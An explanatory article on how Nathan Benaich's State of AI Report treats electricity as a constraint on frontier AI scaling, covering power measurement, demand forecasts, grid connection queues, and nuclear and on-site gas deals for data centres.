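# Nathan Benaich on electricity as a limit to AI scaling

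## Benaich, his annual report and the measurement of data-centre power

Nathan Benaich is a venture investor and the founder of Air Street Capital, which invests in young companies that build or apply artificial intelligence (AI). Each autumn he publishes the *State of AI Report*, a free slide deck on the year's AI research, business, politics and safety. Since 2024 the deck has covered the electricity supply of data centres, the buildings that house the chips used to train and run AI models. Benaich counts electricity among the physical limits on frontier scaling, the growth in computing used for the most capable models. Most of his figures on this come from banks, technology companies and research groups, and they mix several measures of power that readers can easily confuse.

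### An investor's annual compilation

In *The State of AI Report 2026*, his essay launching the latest edition, Benaich (2026) traces his interest in AI to a doctorate in cancer research and computational biology and says he has invested in the field since 2013. Air Street Capital invests between $500,000 and $10 million at a time in companies in the United States and Europe, according to the report's reference page. The firm announces a third fund, of $232 million, on its own page about the report.

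He started the report in 2018 with the British entrepreneur and investor Ian Hogarth, who remained co-author until 2022. The reference page lists Benaich as the sole author since then, but he signed the 2024 deck with Alex Chalmers, then a colleague at Air Street, and three collaborators worked on the 2025 edition. One of them, Ryan Tovcimak, follows trends in AI computing and power demand, according to the biographies at the front of Benaich's *2025年人工智能现状报告* (2025), a Chinese repost of that deck. The archive index of Air Street Capital's *State of AI Report* lists 156 pages for the first edition, 213 for 2024 and 313 for 2025. The 2026 deck has 244 pages, according to PyTorchKR's *AI 현황 보고서(State of AI) 2026* (2026), a Korean developers' forum post. Every edition ends with forecasts, which Benaich grades a year later.

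Benaich's annual report contains little original measurement. Benaich and Chalmers (2024) described *State of AI Report 2024* as "a compilation of the most interesting things we've seen", and the 2025 edition carries a similar description. A typical slide has a headline giving the authors' interpretation of events, a sentence or two of summary, and bullet points that report other people's findings.

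One slide from 2024 is headlined "Rising compute consumption jeopardises Big Tech's net zero commitments". It shows a forecast by the bank Goldman Sachs that data-centre power demand would grow 160% by 2030, and emissions totals from Google's own environmental report. The inference that AI endangers the climate pledges is Benaich and Chalmers's own, and these figures alone do not establish it. The forecast covers data centres of every kind, and they passed on the bank's remark that demand was already growing sharply before the boom in generative AI. On the web page for the same edition, *State of AI Report 2024*, Benaich (2024) adds that the company emissions figures "covered more than AI alone".

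A reader who wants to check a number on a slide has to go to its original source, because the number on the slide depends on the same assumptions, including any weak ones. Finding the same figure in a bank's research note adds no evidence, because the note and the deck both contain the same estimate.

Benaich's position as an investor matters more for the headlines than for the bullet points. In the 2024 deck, he and Chalmers declared "a number of conflicts of interest" because they invest in or advise, personally or through funds, private and public companies whose work the deck cites. They referred readers to Air Street's portfolio page for the names. Air Street Capital has listed some holdings only as "Unannounced", with a sector and a region, so nobody outside the firm can match every holding against the slides. DeepLearning.AI, an education company, said in its review of the 2025 edition,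 *The Year AI Went Industrial*, that Benaich "acknowledges unspecified conflicts of interest". Benaich (2026) is more specific in the summary of *State of AI Report 2026*, which names Sereact, Wayve, Black Forest Labs and Odyssey as investments when discussing robotics, and Profluent when discussing biology.

None of these disclosures is specifically about electricity. Benaich also calls the report independent because no AI vendor or laboratory sponsors it, which is compatible with his owning shares in AI companies. His firm benefits when AI companies do well, and many of those companies need a lot of computing. This is a good reason to trace growth forecasts back to their source, though it isn't evidence that he has distorted any figures.

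### How power entered the report

In the edition of 10 October 2024, Benaich and Chalmers treated power as a political and environmental matter. They gave it two consecutive slides in the politics section, one on climate pledges and one on energy infrastructure. On the second, they called physical constraints "an often-forgotten blocker on scaling". Looking back on that edition, Benaich writes that AI infrastructure had begun to collide with the availability of power and with technology companies' climate commitments.

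A year later, power was among the report's main themes. Air Street Press' *The State of AI 2025* (2025), the launch essay for the edition of 9 October 2025, declares that "the industrial era of AI begins". The declaration was prompted by Stargate, a plan by OpenAI and its partners to spend $500 billion on American data centres with ten gigawatts of capacity. On the page for that edition, *State of AI Report 2025*, Benaich (2025) writes that such projects need power supplies, construction, financing and local support as well as chips. DeepLearning.AI's reviewer also concluded from the deck that the availability of electricity was a major issue that would shape AI's development.

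The latest edition appeared on 8 October 2026. Under the heading "More AI requires financing, construction, and local consent", Benaich lists power alongside sites, permits, cooling, networking and chips. This account is broader than the one of 2024 because it covers financing and local consent as well as power. Three months earlier, Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) had introduced a companion dataset in which Benaich began to measure, in gigawatts, the computing that leading laboratories have under contract.

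### Power and energy

A gigawatt (GW) is one billion watts. It is a unit of power, the rate at which a site uses electricity or a plant supplies it. Benaich and Chalmers reported a comparison from Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, who said that one gigawatt is close to the output of a substantial nuclear plant, while the data centres of 2024 drew 50 to 100 megawatts, or at most a tenth of a gigawatt.

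Energy is power multiplied by time. Households pay for it in kilowatt-hours, and national statistics usually give it in terawatt-hours (TWh), each of which is a billion kilowatt-hours. A year has 8,760 hours, so a site that draws one gigawatt without a break uses

1 GW × 8,760 hours = 8,760 gigawatt-hours = 8.76 TWh.

A grid operator deciding whether a new data centre will overload the local lines needs to know its power, especially its peak power. Calculating the site's fuel use, emissions or electricity bill requires knowing how much energy it uses. Companies almost always announce data centres in gigawatts, a unit of power, which doesn't show how many hours a year the site will run at that level.

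### From the chip to the building

The gigawatt figure is also ambiguous because people measure a data centre's power at different points. The AI chips draw only part of it. They sit in servers with ordinary processors, memory and storage, and switches connect the servers. IT power is the power drawn by all this computing equipment. Facility power is IT power plus the power used for cooling and lighting and the electricity lost in converting and distributing the supply.

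Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI, puts the ratio of facility power to IT power at 1.4 for a large AI data centre at peak load. A site with 1 GW of IT power may thus need 1.4 GW from outside. The same project can look 40% larger in facility power than in IT power, and writers are not consistent about which they use. Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, for instance, uses IT power when it reports that the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

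In January 2026 Epoch AI published a worldwide estimate of AI data-centre power. Its researchers began with the number of AI chips that Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei had sold, which they inferred largely from the companies' financial documents. They multiplied the number of each type of chip by its thermal design power, the most that the chip can handle at peak use, and then multiplied the total by 2.5 to allow for everything else in the building. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, gives the result as 11.8 GW for the chips and about 29.6 GW for the facilities at the end of 2025.

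| What the figure includes | Power, end of 2025 |
| --- | --- |
| AI chips alone | 11.8 GW |
| All computing equipment (IT power) | about 21 GW |
| Whole sites, with cooling and losses (facility power) | 29.6 GW |

The figure in the middle row appears in neither publication. It is 29.6 divided by the peak ratio of 1.4, assuming that ratio holds across all sites. All three rows describe the same chips.

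For comparison, Epoch AI puts peak demand at about 31 GW for New York State and 19 GW for the Netherlands. These comparisons are like for like, since all the figures are maximums, but they do not imply that AI uses as much electricity over a year as New York does. A state reaches its peak for only a few hours, and the AI figure is a theoretical maximum.

### From capacity to consumption

Converting the estimate into energy takes one multiplication:

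29.6 GW × 8,760 hours ≈ 259 TWh a year.

Real consumption is lower because the calculation assumes that every chip runs at its rated maximum all year. A chip's draw varies with its workload, and chips sit idle between jobs. Epoch AI also counts chips from the quarter they are sold, including any that draw nothing because they are still in a warehouse or in a hall that has no electricity yet. If the sites averaged 60% of their maximum (an arbitrary figure, for illustration), they would use about 155 TWh.

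The 259 TWh is also too high for 2025, even as an upper limit, because it is based on the stock of chips in December, after a year of rapid growth. Stanford HAI's quarterly series more than doubled from 13.5 GW at the end of 2024 to the end of 2025. It averaged about 22 GW over the year, so constant full use would have consumed roughly 194 TWh.

The factor of 2.5 is also open to doubt. Epoch AI derived it from one design, a data centre filled with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 servers, and warns that the true overhead varies from site to site. A factor of 2.5 means that the chips take 40% of the power. Ritchie's *How much electricity does AI consume?* gives a share of 50% to 60% for the data centres of hyperscalers, the largest cloud computing companies, such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon. At those shares, 11.8 GW of chips would need only 20 to 24 GW of facility power. The two sets of numbers are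 not quite comparable, since Ritchie's refer to energy and Epoch AI's to peak power, but the gap is large enough that "about 30 GW" is best read as a rough figure on the high side. The estimate also omits minor chip makers such as Groq, Cerebras and Intel. Including them would raise it, but Epoch AI does not expect the result to change much.

Finally, the estimate covers AI chips and what supports them. It omits the servers that store files, host websites and process payments, so comparing it with a forecast for all data centres, such as Goldman Sachs's, requires an adjustment.

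### How a data centre gets its electricity

A large data centre needs a grid connection, which means both approval to draw power from the public network and the equipment to do so. The network operator has to confirm that existing lines can carry the extra load at its peak, and often someone has to build a substation or new lines first. Columbia Business School reports that long connection queues in the United States push developers to choose sites based on where power is available. Mytton (2026), in *AI data center energy in 2026*, argues that the difficulty lies in delivering electricity "to the right place at the right time", which depends partly on transmission lines, substations and transformers. A country can therefore have enough power stations in total and still be unable to supply a particular site.

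Many developers also sign power purchase agreements, which are long-term contracts to buy electricity from a named generator or supplier. In 2024, Benaich and Chalmers cited Microsoft's agreement to buy the whole output of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania once its owner had restarted it. The dependable income from such an agreement can help the generator finance a new plant or reopen an old one. The electricity usually travels over the public network, so the buyer still needs a grid connection at the data centre, and the contract does not move the buyer up the queue for one.

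On-site generation reduces that dependence. The developer installs generators, most often gas-fired, at or beside the data centre and uses their output directly. Engineers call this supply "behind the meter" because it reaches the site without passing through the utility's meter. In the 2024 deck, Benaich and Chalmers said that a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia chips belonging to Elon Musk's company xAI was "thought to be powered by gas generators". Some sites use these generators until they are connected to the grid, and others keep them as a permanent supply.

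These arrangements can take years to complete, so a gigawatt figure also needs a label showing whether the capacity is announced, contracted or operating. Announced capacity is a plan that a company has made public. Mytton calls an announced data centre "a claim on power, land, equipment, cooling, interconnection, and political permission". Contracted capacity has an agreement behind it. Operating capacity is running, and is the only kind that consumes electricity.

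## The argument that electricity limits frontier AI

Benaich's State of AI Report, published in October 2025, put "power constraints at the center of frontier competition", according to *AI Infrastructure Is Becoming Local Politics*, a later page on the report's website. In *The Year AI Went Industrial*, DeepLearning.AI's reviewer took the report to mean that the main barriers had shifted from technology to "capital, politics, and physics". In an interview with the investor Matt Turck the same month, Benaich described power as both a bottleneck and a competitive advantage, and put the capital cost at about $50 billion per gigawatt. Power can be both because a shortage that holds everyone back favours the companies that have already secured a supply.

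By July 2026 Benaich had broadened his claim, writing on Air Street Press that the constraint had "moved outward to power, land, cooling, interconnect, permitting, debt, and offtake". (Offtake is a customer's commitment to use the capacity.) Listing power as one of seven constraints is a weaker claim than calling it the bottleneck, at least if a bottleneck is the one input whose shortage sets the pace. None of the nine forecasts in the October 2026 edition concerns power, but this is weak evidence of how much weight he now gives it, since he chooses forecasts that he can grade a year later.

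The reasoning behind these statements has roughly four premises. This is a reconstruction and not Benaich's own wording:

1. Progress at the frontier needs more computing.
2. More computing needs more electricity, even though chips and models are becoming more efficient.
3. Electricity supply and grid connections grow more slowly than companies can buy chips and put up buildings.
4. No workaround closes the gap in time.

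The conclusion that electricity limits frontier scaling could mean that developers get their power late, that they get it on time but pay more, or that beyond some point they cannot get more, which would be a ceiling. CSIS, a Washington think tank, warns in the full title of its essay *The Rise of "Watt's Law"* that power could "put a ceiling on American innovation". Benaich uses the word "bottleneck", which commits him only to a delay.

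### Progress and computing

The computing used to train frontier models grows about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. On his page for the 2025 edition, Benaich writes that much of that year's progress came from models that take more steps before answering, such as checking their work and trying alternatives. Those steps add to demand because they use computing every time someone asks a question, as well as during training.

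Progress also comes from better algorithms, which get more out of the same chips. S&P Global (2026), a financial information company, reports fast efficiency gains in both models and hardware. If better algorithms accounted for most of the progress, an electricity shortage would matter much less.

But finding better methods takes computing too. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs made up less than a quarter of research computing spending at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. The rest went on experiments, dead ends and unreleased models. Better algorithms come partly from those experiments, and a laboratory with more computing can try more ideas. It also needs computing to serve its customers.

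The premise holds in a weaker form. More computing speeds up progress, but a laboratory that couldn't get any more would still improve its models, probably more slowly. Even if a hard limit on electricity capped frontier scaling, AI could therefore still become more capable.

### Efficiency and total use

Epoch AI finds that the energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by roughly 40% a year. That sounds like a reason to expect electricity demand to level off, but computing has grown much faster. The largest data centre's computing capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024, by Epoch AI's count, while the record for IT power has doubled every ten months. As annual growth rates, these are:

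Computing: 2^(12/7) ≈ 3.3 times a year

IT power: 2^(12/10) ≈ 2.3 times a year

Computing per watt: 3.3 ÷ 2.3 ≈ 1.4 times a year

The last line matches the 40% improvement in hardware, so the power trend already includes the gains from better chips. Efficiency would have to improve 3.3-fold a year to hold the largest site's power steady while its computing grew at this pace.

A popular objection is that a single query uses little energy. Epoch AI reports that one chatbot query uses less energy than a microwave oven does in ten seconds. For a one-kilowatt oven that is 2.8 watt-hours, and at that rate one gigawatt could supply more than eight billion queries a day. This figure addresses worries about the footprint of a single question, but it is of little use to a grid operator, because total use also depends on the number of queries, on long tasks that call a model many times, and on training.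 According to Epoch AI, training the final version of Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in July 2025, took as much energy as a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year.

The growth of the largest site also overstates the growth of the whole industry, because a company can set a record by putting in one place what it would otherwise have spread over several. S&P Global estimates that AI data-centre power demand is growing about 19% a year in the United States and 16% worldwide. At 19%, demand doubles in four years rather than ten months. S&P Global also asks whether efficiency gains in AI and the wider economy could eventually offset what AI consumes. They might, but its growth rates show that they haven't yet.

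### Forecasts of American demand

US electricity demand had grown by less than 1% a year on average over two decades, according to a July 2025 report by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. Since ChatGPT launched in November 2022, demand has risen by more than 4%, more than it grew in the previous 15 years, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact* (2026). That increase covers every use of electricity, so AI accounts for only part of it.

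Benaich's website relies on two official forecasts. The State of AI Report cites Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory for data centres' share of US electricity in 2023 and the likely range of that share in 2028. It cites the US Department of Energy for a possible share in 2030. Both forecasts cover all data centres, whereas Anthropic and Epoch AI have forecast the power needs of AI alone, in gigawatts.

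| Forecaster | What the forecast covers | Forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory | All US data centres, share of electricity | 6.7% to 12% by 2028, from 4.4% in 2023 |
| US Department of Energy | All US data centres, share of electricity | Up to 9% by 2030, from 4% in 2023 |
| Epoch AI | US AI data centres, power | 20 to 30 GW by late 2027 |
| Anthropic | US AI sector, capacity | At least 50 GW by 2028 |

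Anthropic's figure is for a later date than Epoch AI's, which could explain why it is so much higher. A rise from 30 to 50 GW within a year or so would be slower than the doubling of AI capacity worldwide in 2025. Anthropic also has a stake in its forecast, because it buys computing on a huge scale and gains if the government speeds up the supply of power.

The Berkeley forecast ranges from 6.7% to 12% of US electricity. Epoch AI puts average US generation at about 500 GW, so the gap between the two figures is about 26 GW, nearly as much as Epoch AI expects all American AI data centres to need by late 2027. A national shortfall is forecast by subtracting expected supply from expected demand, so this much uncertainty about demand can create a shortfall or remove one. WRI, an environmental research institute, calls the variation between projections extreme and worries that households and other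 businesses could end up paying for unneeded equipment if utilities build for demand that never arrives.

Global projections also need care because they depend on the growth assumed. *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* (Gillett, 2026) cites a joint projection by Epoch AI and an energy research institute of 100 GW for AI worldwide in 2030 "if the 2025 growth rate stays steady". The industry added about 16 GW in 2025. Adding the same amount every year would bring the total past 100 GW in 2030, while doubling every year would do so before the end of 2027.

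### Slow grids and fast buildings

The third premise rests on data centres being faster to build than to connect to the grid. Epoch AI puts the construction time of Stargate Abilene, OpenAI's flagship site in Texas, at about two years, and xAI reportedly built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days. S&P Global reports queues for a grid connection of six years or more in key markets. *Everything in Tech Gets Faster. The Grid Doesn't* (Diamandis, 2026) cites similar figures from the energy investor Ramez Naam. Connecting new power to the grid took 15 months twenty years ago, while a request made in Texas today means waiting until 2032, and gas turbine makers have sold their output seven years ahead. Diamandis and Naam are investors offering commentary, but S&P Global also reports long waits.

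People who make this argument often compare the United States with China. The technology writer Azeem Azhar cites figures from the energy think tank Ember showing that China added 355 GW of generating capacity in 2023 and the United States added 29 GW. The gap is real, but it exaggerates China's advantage in AI, because the capacity serves a whole economy, most of which has nothing to do with data centres, and because solar and wind farms produce much less over a year than their rated power would suggest. The United States doesn't need to match China's total to supply its own data centres. In Epoch AI's comparison, 30 GW is about 5% of average American generation and 2.5% of China's. It would be about 25% of Japan's, half of France's and 90% of Britain's, so a national limit is much more plausible in those countries.

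Gillett agrees with Mytton that the problem is mostly delivering electricity, and thinks the United States has enough of it for its data centres. This view supports Benaich on grid connections but counts against any version of his claim in which the country is running out of power.

The growth of the largest sites is harder to reconcile with the premise. An earlier Epoch AI study of leading AI supercomputers found that their power requirements doubled every year up to 2025. The newer series for whole data centres, with its ten-month doubling, shows slightly faster growth during the period when power was supposed to be holding the industry back. The two datasets count different things, so the apparent acceleration may not be real, but neither shows a slowdown.

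Benaich could reasonably reply that a record reflects only the company that did best at finding power, so it would keep rising even if dozens of other projects were stuck in a queue. Epoch AI's analysis also runs to 2028, so part of it depends on sites that companies have yet to finish. The trend cannot continue for long, either. Starting from a one-gigawatt site at the beginning of 2026, ten-month doubling would produce a 28 GW site four years later, close to the peak demand of New York State. The supercomputer study's slower trend, extended from a smaller base, gives 9 GW for 2030.

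The International Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body that advises on energy policy, reports in *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* that the surge came "even with tightening bottlenecks". It lists gas turbines, transformers and chips among the things in short supply. The chip shortage fits poorly with the strict version of Benaich's claim, because more electricity would not help a company that has power but no chips to use it. His longer list of bottlenecks from July 2026 fits these findings better than a single bottleneck does, although it omits chips.

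### Ways around the queue

In December 2025 four Epoch AI researchers, Anson Ho, Yafah Edelman, Josh You and Jean-Stanislas Denain, argued that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. How much of a bottleneck it is depends largely on what developers can do while they wait for a grid connection. Most commonly, they burn gas on site. Stargate Abilene, for example, was planned to start on its own gas generation and add a grid connection as it grew. The turbine shortage limits how many other developers can do the same.

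A data centre can also get power that would otherwise be unavailable by agreeing to cut its load sharply when the grid is busiest. Epoch AI puts this at about 1% to 5% of the time, or 88 to 438 hours a year. This works because utilities build their networks for peak demand, so much of the capacity is idle at other times. It doesn't help where no power line reaches the site, and the operator has to accept that expensive chips will sometimes sit unused.

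Developers could also split a training run between sites with spare power. In October 2025 Jaime Sevilla and Anton Troynikov of Epoch AI described a 10 GW run spread over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. They expected companies to build multi-gigawatt sites first. Epoch AI saw no need to split runs until about late 2027, because Microsoft's planned Fairwater data centre would have twice the computing capacity that the largest run was likely to require by then. Splitting a run reduces the power needed at any one site, but every site still needs its own connection and total demand stays the same. It also adds points of failure in the network.

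A laboratory can also grow by taking a larger share of the computing that already exists. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) argues this from estimates that its author calls tentative. OpenAI's power capacity tripled in 2024 and again in 2025, much faster than any national grid could grow. Anthropic and OpenAI could keep gaining share for a few more years. In the short run, this is a serious objection to the fourth premise, because the leading laboratories can grow faster than the electricity supply. But no company can use more than all of the world's AI computing, and Epoch AI thinks scaling beyond that point would need an economic transformation.

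### The cost of a gigawatt

Benaich's figure of $50 billion per gigawatt is well above Epoch AI's figure of roughly $30 billion. Epoch AI divides the cost of construction and IT equipment by facility power. For example, it puts Stargate Abilene at $32 billion for about one gigawatt. Gillett expects the same project to cost "well over $40 billion" and to draw 1.2 GW at peak, which is at least $33 billion per gigawatt. Diamandis also gives $50 billion per gigawatt and attributes $35 billion of it to chips. His figure and Benaich's may match only because both men were repeating a common industry estimate.

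Part of the gap could come from the unit. If the $50 billion buys a gigawatt of IT power, the site as a whole draws about 1.4 GW, and the cost per gigawatt of facility power falls to

$50 billion ÷ 1.4 ≈ $36 billion.

That would account for about two-thirds of the difference. Newer, more expensive chips or the cost of land and on-site power plants might explain the rest.

On either figure, electricity is a small part of the bill. Suppose a one-gigawatt site runs all year and pays an illustrative price of $60 per megawatt-hour. It would use 8.76 million megawatt-hours and pay about $0.5 billion, so doubling the price would add another $0.5 billion a year. If $35 billion of chips lose their value evenly over five years, leaving them idle for one year wastes $7 billion. A company whose chips are waiting for power would therefore gain by paying double, and Diamandis says that OpenAI or Anthropic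 would accept such an offer at once. A higher electricity price is unlikely to stop frontier scaling by itself. Delay costs more, though a company that expects it can reduce the loss by ordering its chips later.

Capital may not be the immediate obstacle either, although Benaich's July 2026 list includes debt. In an August 2026 case study of Anthropic, listed on Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, Campbell Hutcheson of Epoch AI judged that financing was unlikely to be the immediate blocker to growth in frontier computing. The IEA reports that five large technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, and it expected that to rise by 75% in 2026, to roughly $700 billion. Not all of that $700 billion goes into AI data centres, but if it did, it would pay for 14 GW at Benaich's price and 23 GW at Epoch AI's. The lower price makes the electricity problem harder, because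 the same money buys more sites that need a connection.

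## Nuclear and gas deals and their emissions

The energy slide in the 2024 deck includes one nuclear contract, Microsoft's agreement to buy the output of Three Mile Island. Benaich and Chalmers could not have included Google's and Amazon's reactor deals, which were announced days after the deck came out on 10 October 2024. Most of the slide is about the grid. Microsoft and OpenAI had estimated internally that a planned supercomputer called Stargate might need as much as 5 GW. Benaich and Chalmers compared this with the 6.8 GW of the Grand Coulee Dam, the largest power plant in the United States, and concluded that a data centre that size would need its own power plant. They also listed Ireland, Germany, Singapore, China and the Netherlands as countries that had restricted data centres because of worries about capacity.

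In his launch post for the same edition, Benaich wrote of "nuclear power plants being fired up just to service AI-related demand". This was premature, because Microsoft had signed a contract but Three Mile Island was still years from producing electricity.

Benaich writes much less about energy deals in his summaries of the next two editions. His page for the 2025 edition discusses the power that Stargate would need, but neither that page nor his launch essay for 2026 names a reactor or a gas plant. He mentions nuclear power in the essay only as a comparison, citing a Gallup survey from March 2026 in which 71% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area and 53% opposed a nuclear plant. He concludes that local consent already determines which projects can proceed. Local opposition could also affect the nuclear deals, since a developer who wants to put a new reactor beside a data centre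 may face objections to both.

Technology companies have mostly got nuclear and gas power in three ways. They buy the output of an existing or restarted reactor, commit to reactors not yet built, or burn gas on site.

### Buying from an existing or restarted reactor

Before a closed reactor can sell electricity again, its owner has to repair the plant, hire and train staff, and satisfy the nuclear regulator. The power purchase agreement helps the owner finance this work, but the buyer normally pays only for the electricity delivered, so the owner bears most of the direct cost of a delay. The buyer still has to find other power in the meantime.

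Constellation Energy owns Three Mile Island and has a 20-year contract with Microsoft, according to a post on the blogging site DEV Community. The reactor has a capacity of 835 MW and a promised restart in 2027, according to *Power Generation*, a chapter of The Machine Behind AI, an anonymous online guide to the industry. This reactor, which closed in 2019 because it was losing money, is not the one that partly melted down in 1979. As of December 2026, the 835 MW is contracted capacity, and the promised restart date is still ahead.

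If the reactor runs 90% of the time (a typical figure for an American plant), it will produce

0.835 GW × 8,760 hours × 0.9 ≈ 6.6 TWh a year.

That is about three-quarters of what a one-gigawatt data centre uses when it runs without a break.

Restarting a reactor adds supply to the grid, but a contract with one that is already running usually doesn't. The Machine Behind AI also lists a 20-year agreement between Meta and the Clinton nuclear plant, in Illinois, for 1.1 GW. Clinton was already supplying other customers, so if Meta adds 1.1 GW of new data centres, other plants have to generate another 1.1 GW to keep those customers supplied. The agreement adds electricity only if Clinton would otherwise have closed, which is hard to prove either way.

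Few closed reactors are in good enough condition to restart, so companies that want much more nuclear power will need new plants.

### Committing to reactors that nobody has built yet

*The energy economics of our civilization's digital cathedrals*, an article from the venture capital firm Lux Capital, mentions Google's partnership with Kairos Power, a start-up that designs small reactors. Google is backing seven of these reactors, according to EduHeal Foundation's *Locked in the volt*. When the companies announced the deal in October 2024, they promised up to 500 MW in total, with the first reactor by 2030 and the rest by 2035. None is running yet. Even if Kairos builds all seven on schedule, they will supply about half the power a one-gigawatt site needs.

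In this arrangement, the developer has to finish the design, get a licence, build a first unit and then build more, ideally at a lower cost each time. Investors pay for most of the early work. The technology company contributes mainly by promising to buy the electricity, and may also invest directly. Its promise is often conditional, binding it only if the developer meets certain terms, for example on price or timing. The IEA describes the technology sector as a major source of momentum for nuclear and advanced geothermal power, and refers to a pipeline of these "conditional offtake agreements".

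New reactors would add supply, which is the main attraction of the arrangement for everyone else on the grid. But first-of-a-kind reactors often run late and over budget, and a start-up can run out of money before it finishes one. If that happens, the buyer loses little beyond anything it has invested, so a signed agreement is weak evidence that the power will arrive. The reactors are also promised for the 2030s, which is too late to ease the current shortage or supply a laboratory that needs another gigawatt in 2027.

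Climate pledges help explain why technology companies sign these deals anyway. The programmer Simon Willison notes that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon all have net-zero targets, which are promises to cut or cancel out their emissions, and he links these targets to their interest in nuclear power. A running reactor emits almost no carbon dioxide, and it produces electricity at night and in calm weather.

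Nuclear deals get more attention than their share of the contracts justifies. S&P Global's *2026 US Data Centers and Energy Report* finds that wind and solar made up roughly 80% of the carbon-free capacity that four hyperscalers contracted in the United States in one year. Worldwide, the technology sector accounted for around 40% of all corporate power purchase agreements for renewables in 2025, according to the IEA.

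### Burning gas on site

Gas is popular because developers can get gas power sooner than an American grid connection, which takes 36 to 84 months according to *The sprint*, a study by the Dutch bank Rabobank. To avoid leaving a finished building empty, a developer can install generators, arrange a gas supply, get an air-quality permit where the law requires one, and start up without the grid. The developer pays for this either directly or through a fee to a specialist company that owns and runs the equipment.

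Rabobank puts the wait at 90 days for fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it, and three to seven years for the largest turbines. Developers who can't wait for a large turbine use substitutes. E&E News' *Data centers increasingly turn to off-grid gas* describes truck-mounted generators, as well as turbines originally designed for aircraft or cruise ships.

The 2024 deck's example was xAI's cluster in Memphis, Tennessee. The company brought in 14 mobile gas generators of 2.5 MW each, which Willison reports were apparently exempt from an air-quality permit if they stayed in one place for no more than 364 days. Together they could supply 35 MW, which was enough to get the site started but only half of what the chips alone could draw at full load (100,000 Nvidia H100s rated at 700 watts each, or 70 MW). The site was operating in 2024, and xAI has since ordered up to 60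 gas turbines, according to National Law Review's *Turbines at the Fence Line* (2026).

Later projects are larger. *Bypassing the Grid*, by the energy-project tracking company Cleanview, cites a December 2025 *Financial Times* report that OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, would have ten turbines with a combined 361 MW. Meta planned 200 MW at its Prometheus cluster in Ohio.

On-site gas adds generating capacity to the country but generally none to the public grid. It helps other customers because the data centre isn't competing with them for the same power lines, but it can also hurt them because developers are buying turbines that utilities want.

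A site that relies on its own generators also has to buy more capacity than it needs to meet demand, because turbines break down and need maintenance, and a site without a grid connection has no other backup. The IEA estimated in 2026 that 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas could be powering American data centres by 2030, and warned that this would mean building 30% to 70% more generation than the demand requires, according to Energy Central's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. A utility needs less spare capacity per gigawatt of demand because it can share its spare plants among millions of customers. Overbuilding also makes the turbine shortage worse.

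Reserve generators don't deal with sudden changes in load. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports repeated swings in AI server load of more than 50% of rated capacity within a second. In a one-gigawatt hall, demand would rise or fall by half a gigawatt almost at once, which a large grid can absorb more easily than a row of turbines can. Batteries can smooth these swings, but they add to the cost. Analysts quoted by S&P Global (2026) include smoothing among the main uses of batteries at data centres.

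Estimates of how much on-site power is coming differ greatly, mostly because they count projects at different stages. *How AI is powered* (2026), from the Better Data Center Project, which studies data centres and their pollution, counts planned capacity. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, counts only binding equipment orders. Customers placed about 20 GW of these orders in the second quarter of 2026 alone.

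| Source | What it counts | Capacity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| S&P Global | Planned power of all kinds located with data centres | 180 GW, about 50 GW of it expected within five years |
| Better Data Center Project | Planned gas plants dedicated to data centres | 177 GW |
| Rabobank | Proposed on-site power in the US, over 80% of it gas | More than 130 GW |
| SemiAnalysis | Binding equipment orders for on-site power at AI data centres | 75 GW |
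| IEA, via Energy Central | On-site gas that could power US data centres by 2030 | 15 to 27 GW |

The IEA's range is far below the capacity on order. Some of the equipment ordered may be spare, and some may be for delivery after 2030. SemiAnalysis itself sees "substantial execution risk" between a firm order and a working plant. Plans are even weaker evidence than orders. Energy Central points out that Fermi America's proposed 17 GW data-centre campus in Amarillo, Texas, had no tenant as of April 2026.

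Cleanview finds that five states account for 83% of the proposed on-site capacity. Texas leads by a wide margin because of its gas fields, pipelines and permissive rules. Developers elsewhere may find it harder to avoid the queue for a grid connection by generating power on site.

### Company emissions and model emissions

In the 2024 deck, Benaich and Chalmers reported that Google's greenhouse gas emissions had risen 48% since 2019 and Microsoft's 30% since 2020. These figures run only to 2023, before companies had installed most of the on-site gas power, and they start from different years, so they don't show which company did worse. Microsoft had pledged to be carbon negative by 2030, which means removing more carbon from the air than it emits. In the launch essay, Air Street Press (2024) judged that the industry's 2030 pledges were "all set to be missed, based on current trends".

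Neither figure measures the energy that a particular model or training run used, as Benaich acknowledges on the web page for that edition. A company's total includes its offices, its suppliers, every other service it runs, and the steel and concrete in data centres not yet used for training. Some of the computing is for customers, who may be training their own models or just storing files. Neither Google's total nor Microsoft's covers a model that xAI trains in Memphis.

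Accounting rules can also make a company's reported emissions differ from the actual emissions of the plants that power it. Benaich and Chalmers noted that more than half of the renewable energy Amazon and Microsoft claimed came from buying clean energy certificates. Each certificate represents a unit of renewable electricity, which may have been generated far from the data centre. A company can buy certificates to lower its reported emissions while the gas plant near its servers runs as before. Critics object to this, and technology companies were trying to influence a review of the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, which sets the rules. On-site gas is harder to offset because, if a company owns the turbines, their exhaust counts as its direct emissions, which certificates for purchased electricity don't cancel.

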